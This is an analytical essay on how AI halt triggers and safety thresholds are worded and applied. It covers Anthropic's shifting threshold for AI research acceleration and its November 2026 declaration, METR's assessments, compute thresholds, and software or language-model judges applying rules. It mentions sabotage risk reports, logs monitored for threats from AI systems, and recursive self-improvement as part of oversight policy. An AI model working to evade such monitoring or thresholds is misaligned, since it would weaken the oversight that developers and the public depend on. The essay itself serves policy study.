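METR's margins of error are wide. According to Understanding AI, the range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, so a trigger at 40 hours, a normal working week, would fall inside it. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticizes the substantial overlap between the ranges for GPT-4 and the much stronger Sonnet 3.5, which were released fifteen months apart. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may measure a model some time after its release or not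 at all, so a trigger tied to METR's figures would need a rule for models that METR has not measured.

### Who bears the doubt

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for the speed of AI progress. It applies when general progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the speedup is plausibly due to AI doing more of that research. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

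Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. This may well be right, but METR's estimated range does not settle it, because the range extends well below and above two. A drafter could specify how to handle this uncertainty by stating which part of the range counts. METR's estimate would clearly meet a trigger that required only the upper end to reach two, but would clearly fall short if the lower end had to.

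This choice also affects how developers behave. A developer that must stop when the upper end crosses the line gains from more precise testing, because a narrower range usually has a lower upper end. If the lower end decides, the developer gains from imprecise tests and scarce data. Someone who fears a missed dangerous model far more than a needless halt should therefore prefer the upper end. Testers would still have to calculate the range, and ErnestScribbler's analysis shows that they could disagree about which sources of error to include.

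### When a count is enough

A numerical threshold settles a case most reliably when the case is far from it. The deficit forecast in the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings case exceeded the relevant threshold by $28.6 billion, so the choice of economic assumptions did not affect the size of the cut. A training run of 10^27 operations is a hundred times the EU threshold. Disputes about discarded samples or chip speed might double or halve the estimate, but they would not bring the run below the threshold, so an auditor could order it to stop without resolving them.

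Developers can plan their runs around a threshold, however, so more cases may fall close to it than would by chance. If the threshold is 10^25 operations, a company planning 1.2 × 10^25 could trim its run with little loss, but one planning 10^27 would have to give up 99% of the computation, which might defeat the purpose of the project. A crude limit therefore works best on developers whose plans exceed it by a wide margin.

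Training computation can also be estimated before training starts, because a developer has to reserve chips in advance, whereas a test requires a model to exist. Under the AI Act, developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, and they may learn this before the main training run. A test may come too late if the danger might come from the training itself or from someone stealing the weights soon afterwards. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* also describes training computation as harder to manipulate than the number of parameters or the size of the dataset. This is plausible for most of a training run, though the exemption for public synthetic data shows how a counting rule can make manipulation easier.

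The Frontier Model Forum thinks compute thresholds are at best a first filter for deciding which models need closer examination. The Commission treats its lower threshold of 10^23 operations in much the same way. A speech transcription model trained with 10^24 operations exceeds the threshold, but it is not a general-purpose model if it can do little else. A model below the threshold may still qualify if it is unusually versatile. These exceptions avoid some foolish results, but they require someone to assess what the models can do.

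For the most capable models, the AI Act gives the number more force. A developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 operations can argue that it is not among the most advanced, but the developer must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. It cannot avoid classification by citing the safeguards it has added. A halt trigger could work the same way. Training would stop at, say, 10^27 operations, and the developer could then try to show that it was safe to continue. Officials would still need judgement to decide whether to lift the halt, but any delay or indecision would prolong the halt rather than postpone its start.

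A trigger like this would stop some harmless projects, including very large models for forecasting the weather, until their developers obtained permission. It would also miss a dangerous model that needed only 10^26 operations. Those are reasons to choose the number carefully and lower it as training becomes more efficient. They are weaker reasons to replace it with a description such as "the work of a skilled AI researcher", because the drafter would lose a condition that auditors can check before training starts. The drafter could instead require a halt when either condition is met, so that the count would still trigger a halt for the largest runs while people argued about the description.

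## How companies' own thresholds have been read and disputed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company has reworded this threshold several times since 2024 and published many of its reasons, so outsiders can follow how people read it as models came closer to meeting it. In November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, one day after judging that its newest released model had not.

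### Late tests and replaced tasks

The policy's first version took effect in September 2023. A year later, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and listed four ways it had fallen short of "the full letter" of the policy. Two involved ambiguous wording.

Anthropic's policy required it to test its models for dangerous capabilities every three months, and it finished its latest round three days late. It called the definition of the interval ambiguous. The three months could run, for example, from the end of one round to either the start or the end of the next. Anthropic had also replaced some placeholder tasks that the policy specified for testing whether a model could work by itself. It believed the new tasks better measured the intended level, "tasks taking an expert 2-8 hours", but on one reading it should have amended the policy first.

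The other two shortfalls did not depend on ambiguous wording. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as keeping the best of several attempts. In one field, testers had not designed their tests to establish the policy's sixfold safety margin and had no reliable way to predict one.

More careful wording would have removed both ambiguities. Version 2.0 of the policy, in October 2024, defined the interval more clearly and lengthened it to six months. But Anthropic replaced a rule with a standard, in Kaplow's terms, instead of writing a better list of tasks. It dropped prespecified tests and required its staff to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold. It explained that fixed tests might miss new dangers or prove too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

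### Ruling out an entry-level researcher

Version 2.0 also introduced a threshold for AI that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025, version 2.1 split it into two levels. The lower level, AI R&D-4, was the ability to "fully automate entry-level AI research work". The higher level was the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", meaning the combined growth of computing power and efficiency. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy then matched capability levels with required safeguards and included a commitment to pause.

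On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Part of the difficulty was vagueness. "Entry-level AI research work" has no sharp boundary, so it is unclear whether a model can do that work if it handles nearly all of a junior researcher's tasks but needs help once a week. The rest was missing information, since no short test shows how a model would perform over months in a job.

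Anthropic made it less important to decide whether a model had crossed its AI R&D-4 threshold. Crossing it would have obliged the company to write a case describing the most pressing risks from a model with bad goals and how it had reduced them. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6. OpenAI acted on a similar principle in August 2026, when it paused some work on Astra before deciding whether Astra was a Critical model.

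A developer that takes a precaution whenever it is unsure whether a threshold has been met avoids arguing over the threshold's wording, but it has to be willing to accept the burden each time. A report takes some staff time. A halt that lasts until the doubt clears is far more burdensome, so few companies would adopt one voluntarily.

Anthropic argued in its February risk report that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. After seeing additional private material, METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. This criticism of Anthropic's argument does not imply that METR thought the model was dangerous.

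### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic rewrote its whole policy on 24 February 2026, as version 3.0. The new threshold for AI research referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers soon noticed that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, on 2 April, Anthropic chose the first meaning.

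The two readings differ greatly because researchers' work is only one of the things that make models better. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example of normal progress in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold improvement overall. A company progressing at double speed would have to improve 81-fold (9 × 9) in the time it used to take to improve ninefold.

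If AI helps only with the algorithms and computing power still triples, efficiency has to improve 81 ÷ 3 = 27-fold. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, the algorithms must advance three times as fast as before.

Cotra offers a simple model of how much extra research labour it takes to speed up algorithmic progress. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and if labour and experiments matter equally, the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Tripling the speed therefore takes nine times the labour. Doubling the labour makes algorithmic progress only about 1.4 times as fast, and overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast in Anthropic's example.

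Cotra herself estimates that four to nine times as much labour is needed. She thinks the figure may now be about ten, because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models make them about twelve times as productive. Such reports are weak evidence, but even if they are several times too high, the productivity of the company's researchers had more than doubled before November. The reading chosen in April therefore probably decided whether Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

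Anthropic described the April changes as clarifications that did not significantly alter the policy's substance, but in the changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold, which it said were made to reflect its underlying intent. If Anthropic had always meant the harder test, its own plans stayed the same, but an outsider who had read version 3.0 as setting an easier test would have seen the threshold become much harder to meet.

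In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that he would normally study a new policy's exact wording more closely, but that the basic design principle of this one was flexibility.

### The wording of July 2026

Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, has two routes to the threshold. Anthropic considers it met "if we determine" that either applies.

The first route requires a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers without costing much more than they do. The policy allows a difference in cost of up to a factor of five.

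The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three parts:

1. Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". It has to compare this rate both with the rate it would expect and with the fastest it has observed over at least three model generations, "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D".
2. It must be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering", as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
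3. If the trend continues, it must seem "likely to lead to even greater acceleration".

The changelog describes an awkward case that had come up in discussion, in which AI could make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be while the overall pace stayed constant or even slowed. For example, if a shortage of chips halved the normal pace and AI research tools doubled it again, progress would be twice as fast as without AI but no faster than in previous years.

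Anthropic decided that such a case would not cross the threshold, because it wanted to identify the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI at an increasing pace. A constant pace might continue without speeding up. Anthropic also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The revision followed the pattern that Hart described with the toy car. While AI contributed little to research, nobody had to ask whether "faster" meant faster than before or faster than without AI. Once research could be faster in one sense but not the other, Anthropic had to decide what purpose the threshold served, and that decision settled what its words would mean.

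The new text has its own uncertainties. Version 3.0 used 2018 to 2024 as its standard of comparison, while version 3.4 refers to periods without "significant" AI contributions, and people can disagree about when those ended. The words "if we determine" also make the threshold depend on Anthropic's decision. The policy makes a staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". This officer and the chief executive propose policy changes, and the board approves them.

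### Five statements in nine days

Anthropic next assessed the threshold in its August risk report, which covered its models as of 15 July, and kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". A blog post about the report for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), described the company as sounding noticeably less sure than before because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2".

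On 2 November, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its public share offering, which it had filed with the US securities regulator a week earlier. It now warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, although it had not designated any current model as exceeding it. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A*, reported that the company was also considering changes to its policy to keep humans in control of frontier development. Anthropic had warned in the original filing that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards, and it now admitted that this had already happened.

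METR published two documents on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". From figures in the private version of the August report, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times. This is below two, but METR thought the public version of the report understated the acceleration.

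In the other document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the disagreement.

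The next day, Cotra wrote publicly that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment, and she based her reading on the assessment's public version and the policy's text.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, describes the model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It also judged that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's research staff, which ruled out the first route to meeting it.

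On 10 November, Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In a passage that Zinner quotes, the company said it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The amendment also removed the sentence saying that the company had not designated any current model. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website.

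### How the statements fit together

METR's view of the July models is the easiest to reconcile with Anthropic's. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold. Someone who put the chance at 40% could think it plausible that the models had crossed it and still lean towards thinking they had not.

Anthropic's system card of 9 November assessed a single model, while its filing of 10 November assessed the course of its research, so, as Zinner observes, both statements can be true. But the threshold's second route makes them hard to compare, because it concerns a rate of progress, which belongs to a series of models. Saying that Mythos 5.2 "met" it could mean that progress had doubled by the time the model appeared, or that the model could itself cause progress to double. The words "the model" create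 a similar problem in OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement.

Anthropic moved from "may imminently meet" to "have met" in eight days, but this did not require a change in its models. Under the policy, expecting to meet the threshold is enough, so the company only needed to become more confident about its future models. It has not explained why its position changed. METR's assessment came out during those eight days, but Anthropic had already seen it, since the company had the right to redact it before publication.

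Cotra's reading is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's, because she thought the company had crossed the threshold on its existing record. The second and third parts of the test support her. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR guessed AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, which should be enough to make it "plausible" that AI accounted for a substantial part. Mowshowitz also notes that METR had seen no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns to prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis.

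The first part is closer. It requires Anthropic's progress to be at least double each of two rates. One is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, which is the only one Cotra's summary of the threshold mentions. On METR's central estimate, Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in that earlier period, which is just enough. The other is the rate Anthropic would expect with little or no help from AI. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's figure of 80% that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, so on these figures Anthropic does not meet the second requirement.

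METR's range is too wide for these figures to prove Cotra wrong. But the figures may explain why Anthropic relied on expectations, because a fairly small further acceleration would push both above two. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic reasoned this way without seeing its forecasts.

The earlier period is open to dispute. It included most of 2025, and Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused that year's speedup. If so, the fastest months may belong in the baseline. If three model generations in 2025 advanced at 1.3 times the average for METR's whole period, a company now moving at twice that average would be only about 1.5 times as fast as in its fastest earlier stretch, and it would not have doubled its pace in the sense the policy requires.

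The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with the first Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace, but he no longer finds this tenable once unreleased internal models are included. Estimates that he attributes to Anthropic's system cards rose from at least 1.5 times in late September to about 1.7, and then to about 1.9 with the latest internal models. The policy does not specify whether "the pace of AI progress" means the pace of Anthropic's own models or the whole industry's, although everyone in this dispute measured Anthropic's.

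### Which doubts came from the words

The main disagreements since 2024 fall into different classes, and different remedies would have resolved them:

| What people disagreed or were unsure about | Kind of doubt | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| When a three-month test interval ended | Ambiguity | Defining its start and end |
| Whether new test tasks required an amendment | Ambiguity | Stating who may change the tasks |
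| Whether Opus 4.6 could automate entry-level research | Vagueness and missing facts | A cutoff, and trials lasting months |
| Whether "compress two years" referred to capabilities or to researchers' productivity | Ambiguity | Choosing one, as Anthropic did |
| Whether a constant pace counts if it would have been slower without AI | Open texture | A decision about the threshold's purpose |
| Whether the July models had crossed | Missing facts | Better measurements |
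| Whether Anthropic had crossed by October | Mostly missing facts | The redacted evidence, and agreement on a baseline |
| Whether Mythos 5.2 or the company "met" the threshold | Ambiguity | Naming the thing that must meet it |
| How soon and how surely Anthropic must "expect" a doubling | Vagueness | A date and a probability |

The entry for open texture is debatable. A careful drafter in February 2026 might have foreseen that AI could hold progress steady while other factors slowed it, and Waismann's examples were much stranger. But people who spoke of "doubling the rate of progress" before AI did research had no reason to decide whether the phrase covered such a case. Existing usage therefore gave Anthropic no answer, and it had to supply one.

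By November, people mostly disagreed about facts. METR, Cotra and Anthropic all accepted that the threshold concerned aggregate capabilities, because Anthropic had settled that in April. Rewording the threshold would also do little to settle whether a result was 1.97 or 2, because METR's measurements are far too uncertain to detect a difference of 0.03.

Version 3.4 uses the word "expect" without giving a date by which the doubling must arrive or a minimum level of confidence. A company that believed in 2023 that AI would double the rate of progress by 2030 could be said to have expected it seven years in advance. Anthropic presumably means a nearer date and greater confidence, but, as Zinner points out, its filing doesn't identify the future models, the size of the acceleration or its timing.

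Including expectations still makes sense because test scores show faster progress only after the research behind them has happened, and Anthropic admits that much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators". If it had to observe a doubling before declaring the threshold met, it might start building safeguards months too late for a later generation of models. A forecast gives more time but is harder to check. METR could examine Anthropic's data, and in a dispute about past progress another evaluator could repeat the calculation. Outsiders have little to examine when the company declares what it expects, because it redacted forecasts for future models from METR's public assessment.

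The same wording would cause more trouble in a halt trigger. A developer that wanted to keep training could sincerely report that it did not yet expect a doubling, and its critics would have to dispute a forecast based on information they could not see. Anthropic had less reason to avoid its threshold, because meeting it required no halt.

### What followed from the declaration

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 separated what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally", arguing that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace.

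Under those recommendations for automated research, a developer should make a strong argument that even a state-backed team is not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by misusing or stealing its models. It should also show that employees with full access, up to the chief executive, could not do so, and that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting independently. Meeting the first requirement would probably take security near the fourth of five levels on a scale devised by RAND, an American research organisation.

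Anthropic's own plans at the threshold are less strict:

- complete several ambitious research projects on security against the most capable attackers;
- keep central logs of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search them for threats from staff and from AI systems;
- examine Claude's behaviour systematically, partly by studying its internal workings;
- find weaknesses in its safeguards against misuse more effectively than the outsiders it pays to look for them;
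- publish risk reports on this work, with at least one outside reviewer.

Some of this was under way before November, so the declaration partly described work in progress. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it recorded that on 6 October it had met a goal for finding weaknesses internally, after comparing an automated system with paying outsiders to find weaknesses in its biological weapons filters. Anthropic told investors that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and that further reports would follow.

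The policy does require delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors. In the first, Anthropic has developed or will soon develop a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon. It must then delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, though it may stop delaying if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, can argue convincingly that the risk is contained. It must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies. The first seems unlikely to apply now, because OpenAI is close behind or ahead on many tests. Westover doubts that anyone can yet make such a safety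 argument, which suggests that the second is unlikely too.

The November determination also raised a question about the term "highly capable". The policy defines a highly capable model as one that Anthropic concludes "crosses the threshold" for automated research. When a risk report covers such a model and contains significant redactions, the company must obtain a full external review. But Anthropic declared the threshold met based on models it had not yet built, and it had just judged that Mythos 5.2 did not cross it. On a literal reading, Anthropic could have met the threshold without having a single highly capable model, so its next report might not require that review. The plans listed for the threshold also include an outside reviewer, which suggests that the drafters would want one, although that provision applies to the threshold rather than to a particular model. Anthropic also gave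 METR access voluntarily, so it may accept more scrutiny than its policy requires.

Mowshowitz had predicted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, the company would modify the threshold or find some other way to ignore the event. If a model seemed dangerous without technically crossing the threshold, he expected the company to treat the model as though it had. He would prefer companies to honour their thresholds even when they think a case should not count.

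Anthropic's record fits only part of this prediction. The company revised its threshold twice in the months before November, and the April revision ruled out a reading under which it would probably have met the threshold. But it published both revisions beforehand, with reasons, and then declared the threshold met when it could have pointed to the system card and waited. It also had a legal incentive to disclose, because investors can sue a company that leaves a known risk out of its prospectus, and the declaration committed it to little that it was not already doing.

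## Triggers applied by software or by an AI judge

Anthropic's threshold applies "if we determine" that its conditions hold, so the company with the most at stake makes the decision. A drafter could give the decision to a machine instead. A program could read a model's test results and stop the training run, or a language model could read the trigger and the evidence and answer yes or no. Either would take the decision away from staff under commercial pressure, and may also seem to remove the need for anyone to interpret the rule.

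### Fifty-two programmers and one speed limit

A speed limit looks like one of the easiest laws for a computer to apply. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013). They recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute and gave 52 programmers the data and the route's speed limits. Each programmer worked alone to write software that counted the violations and issued mock tickets.

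According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks. The researchers divided them into three groups with different instructions. One had to implement "the letter of the law". Another worked from a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked, and that the researchers also explained aloud.

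*Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, reports that the programmers' software issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. The programmers all had the same figures for the car's speed and the limit, but they had to answer questions that traffic law leaves open. A police officer with a speed gun usually measures a car once, whereas the sensor took readings continuously. If a driver stays above the limit for a minute, is that one offence or one for each reading? Should a longer period count as a worse offence? On hills, the car sometimes exceeded the limit even with its cruise control set to that speed. Police officers usually tolerate an extra 5 or 10 miles an hour, and the programmers had to decide whether their software should too.

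A computer can run a program without interpreting it, so the regress of notes explaining other notes stops at the code. But each programmer had to interpret the law to write the code. A good specification answers many of the programmers' questions beforehand, but whoever writes it has to interpret the law to answer them.

The same questions would come up in coding a halt trigger. Suppose training must stop once a model scores 60 on a test, and the developer tests a checkpoint every day. The first five scores are 57, 61, 58, 62 and 63. One programmer stops the run at the first score of 60 or more, on day 2. Another worries about lucky results and waits until the average of the last three scores reaches 60, on day 4. A third requires two passing scores in a row and stops on day 5. Each program would run without further human judgement, but the length of the training run would depend on who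 wrote the program.

### Three encodings of one statute

In late 2020, Australian researchers ran a small experiment with three research assistants who, unlike the West Point students, had legal training. The assistants translated parts of Australia's Copyright Act into a programming language made for legal rules. They first had to define terms, such as "is a person", and then combine them into if-then rules.

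In the first week, they worked separately on four sections about fair dealing, which permits some uses of copyright material without the owner's consent. In the second week, they met for two hours to agree on key terms, then separately encoded three other sections. The researchers measured agreement between two people by dividing the number of terms or rules they shared by the average number the two had written. They then tidied the files, for example by standardising capital letters and verb tenses, and measured again.

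| | Terms shared | Rules shared |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1, as submitted | 4.27% | 0% |
| Week 1, after tidying | 39.62% | 16.85% |
| Week 2, as submitted | 57.64% | 1.01% |
| Week 2, after tidying | 84.86% | 38.72% |

These figures exaggerate the legal disagreement because they compare how people wrote the rules, not what the rules did. "If A or B, then C" has the same effect whether someone writes it as one rule or two. Similarly, one assistant treated "research or study" as a single term while another split it into several. With three participants and different sections each week, the experiment also can't show how much the meeting helped. But the researchers found that some differences did concern the meaning of the Act, and that tidying the code could not settle them. They also thought nobody could resolve some difficulties in advance, including doubts about the facts of future cases.

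### Checking the code, or making it the law

Lawyers could check a halt trigger's code before anyone relied on it, but a drafter could not rely on the kind of review tested in *Catala* (2021), by Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko. The paper introduced a programming language meant to be readable by lawyers. The researchers gave French lawyers a two-hour course and showed them part of the US tax code in Catala, with a deliberate error in it. Seven of the lawyers said the code did exactly what the law said, and only two of those seven spotted the error. The researchers found this encouraging after so little training, and noted that the lawyers did not know American tax law.

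Another check is to run the code on past cases. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) reports that earlier projects mostly compared their code with an agency's own software, a calculator or other encodings. These comparisons can find errors, as when the Catala version of France's family benefits revealed a rule missing from another program, OpenFisca. But two programs that contain the same misreading will give the same wrong answer. The best comparison would be with independent records of real decisions, though halt triggers have hardly any because developers have rarely had to halt a model.

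A legislature could avoid mistranslation by making the program the law. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) discusses this option for the rules on tachographs, the devices that record how long lorry drivers spend at the wheel. Computers enforce these rules, but the text is often unclear, so programmers rather than legislators decide what is legal. If the program were the official rule, legislators would have to make those choices themselves, and every driver could run the program to see the result.

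This would work for the calculations in a halt trigger, but someone must still describe the world to the program. Suppose the official code requires the score of "the model" as input, and the developer has a group of 10,000 agents like the one that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. An engineer could enter the score of one agent or of the whole group, and the program would return an answer either way, with no warning. A person applying the trigger might at least notice that it was unclear which score to use.

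### Seven years of work on the strike zone

Making a program the official rule can also change the rule, as Major League Baseball found when it automated ball and strike calls. If a batter doesn't swing, the umpire must decide whether the pitch passed through the strike zone, a space above home plate. The rulebook defines this space clearly, but *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) describes how the league still spent seven years deciding what its camera system should enforce.

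The rulebook zone is three-dimensional. It runs from just below the batter's kneecap to halfway between the shoulders and the top of the trousers, with the batter ready to swing. The automated zone is a flat rectangle above the middle of the plate, from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's standing height. The league had several reasons for the change:

- The tracking system had no measurement point between the hip and the shoulder, so it could not reliably find the top of the rulebook zone.
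- Fans wanted more action, and the league looked for a size that would lead to fewer strikeouts.
- Some curveballs clip the rulebook zone but umpires rarely call them strikes. The umpires warned that players would lose faith in a system that did.

These choices moved the top of the automated zone. For a six-foot batter, it was at 40.3 inches under the league's 2021 setting, 36.7 under the 2022 setting and 38.5 under the present one. Fans nonetheless praised the system for making correct calls, and one thought it was "99% accurate", although the league had published no accuracy figures. Wang and colleagues argue that people should think of such technology as the rule itself, not an approximation of it.

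Replacing what the text describes with what instruments can measure did little harm in baseball, since the league could test each version on thousands of minor-league pitches and everyone could see the results. People who automate a halt trigger would face the same pressure to make that substitution. If the public text still referred to "a skilled AI researcher", outsiders might not realise that the software enforced something else.

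### Whether verified code can live with open texture

Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, argue that open texture does not rule out turning law into code that a computer can verify. In their proposed system, a language model translates legal texts into a formal language based on Catala. A separate verifier program then checks the translation and each step of the reasoning, and rejects whatever fails.

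Catala suits this purpose because the way it handles exceptions exposes some gaps in the law. A statute usually states a general rule and then lists exceptions. If one exception applies, the program returns that exception's result. If two apply, it reports a conflict. If none applies and the general rule's own condition is false, it reports a gap. Suppose a halt law generally permits training, but one exception requires a halt above a score of 60 and another permits isolated university research. The university's isolated model would fall under both exceptions, so the program would report a conflict and leave the choice to people.

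Heydari and Leowald offer two levels of guarantee. For matters such as deadlines and tax calculations, the verifier can prove that the answer follows from the coded rules. For open-textured questions, it can prove only that the argument covers every required step and that the steps follow from each other. People may still disagree about the premises, but they can see where someone made a judgement.

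For the specimen trigger, a verifier could reject an assessment that ignored fine-tuning, or one whose conclusion did not follow from its findings. Auditors could then concentrate on disputed premises, such as "completing these forty projects is the work of a skilled AI researcher". Someone would still have to accept or reject those premises, so verified code would aid judgement but would not make the trigger self-executing.

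The translation is a weaker point. Heydari and Leowald cite a study in which GPT-4.1 turned French tax law into Catala code that was 88.8% syntactically valid, but valid code can still misstate the law. Their verifier would catch contradictions and category mistakes, but probably not a translation that consistently took "can" to mean "can without fine-tuning", because the code would contain neither.

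They also expect open texture to shrink as decisions accumulate, using the philosopher John Horty's account of precedent to explain how. Suppose a court has banned a moped from the park because its speed endangers pedestrians, and has ruled that this danger matters more than the moped's recreational use. A later court must then ban an equally dangerous motorised scooter, but it must allow a child's tricycle, which has only the recreational feature. An ambulance raises a consideration that the earlier court never weighed, so the later court can decide either way, and its decision will guide the next court.

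Assessments of AI models could build up in the same way, since developers may need one for every checkpoint. But most checkpoints of the same model are similar, so assessing each one would add little. A new generation of models is more likely to present a hard case, like the ambulance, and that is when a halt trigger matters most.

### How a language model would apply a trigger

A language model can take a trigger in ordinary English, so nobody has to translate it into code. The process would go roughly like this:

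1. Someone chooses a model to act as judge and fixes its version.
2. Someone writes its instructions, which include the trigger, any definitions and perhaps a method of interpretation.
3. Testers supply the evidence about the model under assessment.
4. The judge model produces its reasons and a yes or no. Because most systems choose words partly at random, the operator may run it many times and take the majority answer.
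5. Software or staff act on the answer.

Unlike ordinary software, a language model used as a judge interprets the trigger's wording in each case. Its training largely determines how it interprets a phrase such as "the work of a skilled AI researcher", and the trigger's drafters usually have no part in that training.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such readings differ. The study reworded 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 principles for its Claude models as requirements, such as that a response must "minimize overall threats to humanity". Five models from three families (Qwen, Llama and Gemma) then judged whether responses in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule.

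For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, including one that required a response to show a desire "solely for humanity's benefit", the figure was above 85%. This measure is strict, because a single dissenting model counts as disagreement. If each of five models independently gave an unusual answer 13% of the time, at least one would do so in half of all cases. Even so, a 13% chance of an unusual answer would matter a great deal to a developer facing a halt.

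The models mostly read the rules broadly. All five tended to read a rule about existential risks to humanity as widely as possible, but most read a rule against harming non-western cultural traditions more narrowly. A drafter therefore cannot use a judge model's reading of one trigger to predict its reading of another.

### Prescribing a method and rewriting the rule

He and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to tell all five models how to interpret the rules. The researchers wrote twelve methods based on those that lawyers use, including a narrow reading of the text and a broad reading for its purpose. They tested these on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, using 5,000 conversations. For every rule, the models disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when they were given no method. Many methods helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user,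 but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

In the same results, changing the prescribed method could change a model's judgement even when the rule and the conversation stayed the same. Whoever writes the judge's instructions can therefore change the outcome without rewriting the trigger.

The other remedy was to rewrite the rules. A language model proposed new wordings, and the researchers kept those that reduced disagreement. They measured disagreement by entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is

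*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*),

where *p* is the share of judges who answer yes. It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they split evenly. If one judge in twelve dissents, it is about 0.41.

Rewriting the five rules in this test lowered their average disagreement scores from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10. The rule about threats to humanity started at 0.413, the score that one dissenter in twelve in every conversation would give. The new version, which included the instruction to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", scored 0.033, which one dissenter in twelve in about 8% of conversations, and none in the rest, would give.

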